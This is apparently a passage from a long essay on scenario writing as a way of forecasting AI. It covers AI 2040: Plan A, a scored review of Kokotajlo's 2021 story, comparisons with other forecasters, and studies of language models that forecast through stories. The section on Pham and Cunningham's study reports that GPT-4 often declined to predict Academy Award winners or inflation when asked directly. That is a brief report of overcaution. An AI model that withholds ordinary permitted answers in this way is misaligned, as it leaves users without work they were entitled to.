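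The centre decided against giving each scenario a probability because it wanted officials to think about each possibility and the decisions leading to it. This avoids the confusion over *AI 2027*'s date, since no scenario is the official forecast. But Convergence Analysis points out that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, and someone then has to decide which group is more likely. An official with ten endings and no probabilities will probably make that judgement privately, perhaps by favouring the most vivid ending.

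### *AI 2040* and the chosen ending

AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. The scenario starts from the outcome its authors want. In the story, America and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040. They open AI research to inspection, let other companies and countries catch up, and hold AI at about the level of top human experts while researchers work on alignment.

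The team limited what it could assume. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat" but its rivals must behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they would benefit. AI Futures Project presents the plan's adoption as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions.

Most of the 2021 rules survive in some form:

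| Rule in 2021 | In *AI 2040* |
|---|---|
| Write forwards and treat earlier years as fact | Kept |
| Choose the most plausible next event | Kept for other countries and for the effects of policies, but not for the American government's choices |
| Don't work towards an ending | Dropped |
| Give dates and numbers | Kept |
| Compare the story with equally specific rivals | Kept, with other plans for AI as the rivals |

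The date rule stayed in place, although Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had commented on drafts, recommended removing the dates so that readers would pay attention to the details instead of the year 2040. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed with Ngo in *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), arguing that critics would have complained if the dates were missing. Kokotajlo had made that complaint about Christiano's stories.

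The team chose some of the dates for reasons other than likelihood. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 2030, the year superintelligence would have arrived without a deal, was the median estimate of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. Kokotajlo himself expected it sooner. The team wanted its scenarios to use different years because it was uncertain about the timing, and this may also stop readers from fixating on 2027. The year in the title, 2040, is even less of a forecast. Alexander says the story has superintelligence follow soon after people hand some powers to AI in 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems say they need that long to be sure it is safe.

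Ngo's larger criticism was that an optimistic forecast makes it hard to tell which events the authors recommend and which they included for realism. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, complained that such stories mix description, prediction and recommendation, and that it is fairly easy to design one that favours a particular outcome. The team replied in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that it wished it had separated the three better, and called the problem "an inherent difficulty of the format". It had published a supplement on the plan's assumptions partly to help with this.

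The team rejected Krier's other point. It said that while writing, it had often found that an idea it liked was inconsistent with another part of the plan, and it had to choose between them. A list of policies wouldn't have imposed that constraint, but a plan can be consistent without being plausible. The homeowner who plans backwards from her birthday party can write a consistent schedule that is implausible because it assumes nobody will find any damp.

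Separate probabilities make it much clearer how optimistic the story is. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the authors gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, a defender of the plan put the chance that the deal would collapse or become much weaker before 2040 at about 50%. If that figure applies to any similar deal, the chance of getting one that holds up until 2040 is about 2.5 to 10%.

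The 50% figure also complicates the claim that everything after the deal is a prediction. The deal is about as likely to fail before 2040 as to hold until then, so the story spends a decade following one of two about equally likely outcomes. This is compatible with the 2021 method, which often requires a writer to choose between equally plausible events. But the authors wanted the deal to last, and a reader can't know whether that preference affected their choice.

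The effect of writing toward a known ending is clearer in the years before the deal. One reader of the announcement thought that presidential candidates competing to sound tough on AI would probably propose taking over the AI companies, an option missing from the story. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story until America and China reach their agreement, apart from minor reforms such as a transparency law. He now thinks serious American regulation would realistically come first and make a deal with China more likely.

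## What the 2021 forecast's results can say about the method

By December 2026, nearly all of the period covered by Kokotajlo's 2021 story had passed. He was broadly right about chatbots, developers having models reason for longer before answering, and useful agents arriving in 2025 and 2026. He was wrong about chip supply and propaganda, which AI has changed much less visibly than he feared. He expected AI to reach a high standard at Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022.

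Kokotajlo told Collier that reality had been closer to his 2021 story than even he expected. That is a strong record for a forecast he wrote more than a year before ChatGPT came out, though how strong depends on the scoring. Even a high score wouldn't show that the forecast did well because he wrote it year by year.

### Splitting the story into claims

A grader has to turn a story into a list of claims before scoring it. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far*, did this for the 2022, 2023 and 2024 entries. He listed everything he could reasonably call a meaningful prediction, including vague remarks such as "The hype is building". He gave each claim 2 points if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. The grading took about an hour, and he relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional web search.

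| Year of the story | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Spicer's own totals are 19, 8 and 6, which add up to 33 claims instead of 35. This hardly changes Kokotajlo's score, because 19 correct claims are 54% of 35 and 58% of 33. The score depends much more on how the ambiguous claims are counted. It is 54% if they all count as wrong, 67% if each counts as half right, and 80% if they all count as right.

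The number of claims is also partly the grader's choice. In one sentence about 2023, Kokotajlo gives the biggest models' size, cost, training time and use of Nvidia's chips, which could count as one claim or four. Spicer also had an OpenAI model, o3-mini, extract the predictions, and it merged several parts of that sentence into one prediction. It found 29 predictions in total, of which he accepted 23, including two he had missed. When it graded the claims for 2022 and 2023 without access to the web, its grades differed from his by 0.75 points on average. Choosing among the three grades at random would have given a difference of about 0.9.

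### Grades that depend on the grader

Kokotajlo assessed the story himself in the 2026 interview with Collier, which covered all five years but only the passages that one of them brought up. Spicer tried to grade every claim but stopped at 2024, so his figures leave out the predictions about AI assistants, the Diplomacy breakthrough and the divided internet of 2026.

| Claim in the story | Spicer, 2025 | Kokotajlo and Collier, 2026 |
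|---|---|---|
| In 2023, revenue is high enough to repay training costs within about a year | Among the most impressive | Right |
| In 2024, nobody builds anything substantially bigger | Among the most impressive | Wrong, because companies did train some bigger models |
| In 2024, the chip shortage eases as new factories open | Among the worst mistakes | Wrong, but too vague to say by how much |
| In 2024, the hype begins to fade | Among the worst mistakes | Not discussed |

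Assessments of the forecast differ most sharply on its claim that models wouldn't get substantially bigger in 2024. Spicer counted the claim as one of Kokotajlo's best, while Kokotajlo agreed when Collier listed it among the things that hadn't happened. There was a shift towards efficiency that year, as well as some larger models, so the grade depends on what "substantially" means. Spicer also marked the passage about hype as a bad mistake, but one commenter told him it seemed "completely on the money".

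Even a numerical prediction can be hard to score. Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Spicer counted this as a success, but a commenter pointed out that the model he had cited used only 3.5 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as much. The commenter suggested Grok-2, at about 3 × 10²⁵, as a better comparison. The prediction was about the largest run, so a smaller model has no bearing on it. In June 2024, the research group Epoch AI's central estimate for the largest run so far was 5 × 10²⁵, which matches the prediction.

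Graders also have to decide how to score a forecast that gets the event right but the year wrong. Suppose the homeowner's story has the builder finding damp in week one, and he finds it in week three. She could get full, partial or no marks. The 2021 forecast has America and China in a "full-on chip battle" in 2024, with export controls. America restricted chip exports to China in late 2022. Astral Codex Ten lists this among Kokotajlo's few errors, while Collier gives him credit for seeing it coming. A literal reader could give him full marks, since he wrote only that the battle was under way in 2024, and it was.

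The Diplomacy prediction is even harder to grade. Meta's system Cicero finished in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022. But Kokotajlo told Collier that this was "kind of cheating", because Cicero's opponents didn't know they were playing an AI. As he remembers it, the researchers thought that people who knew could trick Cicero into giving up its resources. A strict grader might say that AI did not play as well as human experts in 2022, which would make Kokotajlo's date less wrong.

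Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out when someone judges only the overall pace. After ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo said in a comment on *What 2026 looks like* that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were. By 2025 Spicer thought the story had been too cautious about AI's abilities. He still called its overall pace accurate, which is reasonable for the three years together but hides both errors.

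A prediction's grade can also depend on when it is graded. In October 2023 Kokotajlo reversed his prediction about how chatbots would discuss their feelings, because he now expected a few big companies to resist pressure from customers. By 2026 he considered his original prediction partly right, since chatbots' flat denials of having feelings had not really lasted.

### Weighting the claims

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from Astral Codex Ten, points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Spicer tried to allow for this by rating each claim's difficulty from 1 to 5. A 1 meant the claim was already generally known, a 2 that it was expert consensus, a 3 that it was speculative but followed a trend, a 4 that it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and a 5 that it had no trend behind it. He then multiplied difficulty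 by correctness, a measure he took from a report by the research group Arb on how well past futurists had done.

Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 for correctness and 3.37 for the combined measure. Isaac Asimov, whom Arb had graded the same way, averaged 0.82 and 2.50, though Spicer considers the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average. Dividing the combined score by the correctness score gives the average difficulty of the claims each man got right, with partly right claims counting half as much. This is about 2.4 for Kokotajlo and 3.0 for Asimov. By Spicer's ratings, then, Kokotajlo's successes were on average closer to expert consensus than to speculation. But Spicer rated the claims in 2025, when chatbots and agents were familiar, and he may have underestimated how strange some of the claims seemed in 2021.

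Unlike the Brier score, this measure rewards bold guesses. A claim of difficulty 5 with an even chance of being right earns 5 points on average (0.5 × 2 × 5), while a certain claim of difficulty 2 earns 4. The measure also doesn't account for how much of the story depends on a claim. Propaganda and censorship take up more than half of the 2024 entry, so a grader who weighted claims by the space Kokotajlo gave them would mark that year much lower than one who counted propaganda as a single mistake. The grader would still need to know how far AI propaganda had spread. Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong, but told Collier that the effect could be anything from negligible to as large as he had predicted.

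### The method and its author

The score also doesn't show whether Kokotajlo would have done worse with a plain list of predictions. He already followed AI closely, and people he knew at the leading companies had found the story roughly right. Kokotajlo told Thane that he had made basic extrapolations about neglected topics, and Spicer's difficulty ratings are consistent with that explanation.

The insiders' reaction is still weak evidence that they could have written the story themselves. Agreeing with a forecast is much easier than producing one, and reading a plausible account of an event can make it seem more likely. Thane wrote in 2025 that he couldn't have come close to predicting any of it in 2021, but that he had barely known how the technology worked at the time. He also saw that if Kokotajlo's advantage came from watching things that others ignored, it should shrink once many people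 were watching them. *AI 2027* is a second case, still in progress. By early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace *AI 2027* had predicted.

The claims that depend most on earlier years mostly did not do well, although one might expect them to if the method itself had helped. The second chip shortage, the assistants trained on games and the divided internet all depend on earlier events that did not happen as Kokotajlo had written them. The best evidence for the method is the order of the main steps, because the method requires asking what follows from the previous step. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had foreseen each move from text predictors to agents and roughly when it would happen, though he said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years.

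Spicer's grades also fall from 78% right for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. Errors that build up from one year of the story to the next would cause a decline like this, but so would the ordinary difficulty of predicting further ahead. The decline could also be chance. If the claims for 2022 and 2024 had been equally hard and independent, the score for 2022 would still have been higher by at least this much about one time in nine.

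### The stories that nobody remembers

Kokotajlo's story is famous partly because it did well, which makes it a biased sample of stories written this way. Suppose twenty people write such a story and each has a 10% chance of doing this well by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. With five writers, it is 41%.

Few comparable stories seem to have been written in 2021. Kokotajlo had added "Daniel's median future" to the title of "What 2026 looks like" because he hoped others would write their own versions and didn't want to keep such a good title for himself. Nobody wrote one, and he later deleted the addition. Readers had also singled out the story before they could know how it would turn out. A LessWrong moderator featured it as valuable even if most of its predictions proved false. Selection is therefore a weaker objection than it would be if someone had picked the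 best of hundreds of old vignettes. But some selection remains, because few people would now be asking what was good about the method if the story had failed.

The 2021 vignettes from AI Impacts are of little use for comparison with the 2021 forecast, since many had no dates or did not describe what their writers thought most likely. *What 2025 looks like* (Ruby, 2023), an explicit imitation of the forecast by a member of the LessWrong team, is a better comparison. Ruby covered less than three years and already knew about ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the task should have been easier.

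Ruby was right that no model would clearly surpass GPT-4 in 2023. But in the story, OpenAI releases GPT-5 in 2024 and a far more capable GPT-6 early in 2025, and unemployment reaches 10 to 20% that year. OpenAI actually released GPT-5 in August 2025 and did not release GPT-6 that year, and American unemployment stayed below 5%. Ruby also expected AI to take up more than a fifth of the speaking time in the 2024 presidential debate, but the candidates barely mentioned it.

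These mistakes show that imitating the format doesn't guarantee a good forecast, but they are not a clean test of Kokotajlo's rules. Ruby aimed for a story that felt "quite plausible" rather than the most likely one. When a commenter offered to bet up to $600 that unemployment would stay below 10%, Ruby declined, explaining that the figure was not a real prediction. Kokotajlo asked in the comments why a model as capable as GPT-6 had not sped up AI research enough to transform the world by the end of 2025. Ruby admitted feeling some tension about leaving that unexplained. A writer who took GPT-6 as fact before continuing the story would have had to answer the question.

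Others made lists of dated predictions. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) reviews one forecaster's list, which ran from 2022 to 2025. The first prediction was that a LessWrong post written by AI with little prompting would get at least 30 upvotes in 2022. The forecaster graded it "probably D" but admitted not having looked very hard for such a post. Kokotajlo had predicted a similar post with over 100 points for 2025, and he doesn't think that happened either. The forecaster concluded that many predictions had failed, though more had been at least roughly right than expected.

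Forecasts in other forms cause the same disputes. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, predicts AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) identifies his expectation that open-source models would fade as the clearest mistake. Jamie Harris's *How did Leo do?* (2026) instead picks out Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast, and commenters argued over whether an error of less than a factor of two should count as a mistake.

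### A rival list from August 2021

The best available comparison is a list of predictions that Dan Hendrycks posted in the comments under Kokotajlo's story. Hendrycks, an AI researcher who had helped create several widely used tests of language models, knew the field as well as Kokotajlo did and wrote in the same month. He predicted separate developments for each year to 2026 without connecting them in a story. He spent half an hour on the list and said he cared more about drawing attention to possibilities than about precision.

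| Subject | Kokotajlo | Hendrycks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that use web browsers and other tools | People dream of it in 2022, but early apps aren't very useful | Research models start doing it in 2022 | Research models were doing it by 2022 |
| AI that acts over many steps | Diplomacy in 2025, useful assistants in 2026 | Distinctly useful in 2023 | Useful agents arrived around 2025 |
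| The American bar exam | No prediction | AI can pass in 2023 | GPT-4 passed in 2023 |
| MATH, a test of competition problems | No prediction | About 40% in 2024 | 50% by June 2022 |
| Forecasting | No prediction | Competitive on sites like Metaculus in 2025 | Roughly right, depending on the comparison |

Kokotajlo predicted progress on AI agents better than Hendrycks did, and he also foresaw much about chatbots, revenue and the politics of chips that is not in Hendrycks's predictions. Hendrycks predicted AI performance on the bar exam well but badly underestimated progress on a mathematics test he had helped write. Kokotajlo made no prediction about that test. On the few subjects both men covered, Kokotajlo's story was not much more accurate than the notes that Hendrycks, also an expert, wrote in half an hour. But Hendrycks had just read the story, so it may have influenced his predictions.

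Forecasters who gave probabilities for scores on the mathematics test did badly on the 2022 result but better a year later. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the crowd on Metaculus did best on the results for June 2023 and was well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as it predicted. AI experts did slightly worse and were probably overconfident about extreme results. Even on this test, commenters disagreed about whether a later score of 84.3% should count, because the model had been allowed to run computer code. Kokotajlo's story includes no score for the test, so we can't tell from these results how he would have done.

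The last row of the table also depends on scoring. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135 on the main set of questions. Lu concludes that experts hired by Metaculus were far ahead, with a score of 0.02, but that seems to be their median score across questions, while o3's score is an average. The experts' average was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's, although they answered fewer questions.

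### Experiments with stories about the future

Two controlled studies have compared stories with direct predictions, but both used language models instead of people. In *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) used versions of ChatGPT whose training data ended in September 2021. In 2023 they asked these models about the March 2022 Academy Awards. One prompt listed the nominees and asked who was most likely to win. The other asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television and the presenter announces the winner. They ran each prompt 100 times.

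| Award | GPT-4 correct when asked directly | GPT-4 correct in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 25% | 100% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Best Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the large difference in the table comes from GPT-4 refusing to answer. When Pham and Cunningham asked directly about Best Actor, it made no prediction in almost half the trials and named several people in another 26%. When it chose one person, it was right 73% of the time. Asking for a story still did better, but by much less than in the table. A hundred answers about one award are also only one test of foresight, so the table contains five tests, all from the same evening.

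Asking for stories could also make a model give a wrong answer more often. The older GPT-3.5 named J. K. Simmons as Best Supporting Actor in 83% of its stories, compared with 21% of its direct answers, and he didn't win. Results for inflation depended on who was speaking in the story. When an unnamed economics professor read out monthly figures to students, most of the figures were badly wrong. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, the head of America's central bank, GPT-4's predictions were more realistic but varied widely. Neither model would predict inflation when asked directly, so there were no direct answers to compare with the stories.

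Lu's larger study found the opposite. Lu asked the models for probabilities directly, and also for a script in which two famous forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss the question on the day its answer becomes known. The models had the same news articles for both versions. On the main set of 334 questions, eleven of the twelve models did worse with the script, and the twelfth improved only slightly. The Brier score for o3 worsened from 0.135 to 0.199. On a separate set of 130 questions, the gap for o3 was smaller, with a score of 0.138 when asked directly and 0.154 with the script. Lu also had to insist in the prompt that the two forecasters were never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes had them lament a failed prediction.

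Lu's result is stronger because it covers hundreds of different events, but neither study tested Kokotajlo's method. Both asked for a single scene in which the outcome was already known, so the model had to start from the ending, which Kokotajlo had tried to avoid. Neither study had a model write one year, take it as fact and continue to the next.

No known experiment has compared people's forecasts of the same events with and without writing such a story. The closest is the American forecasting tournament, whose scenario training taught people to consider several possible futures instead of following one.
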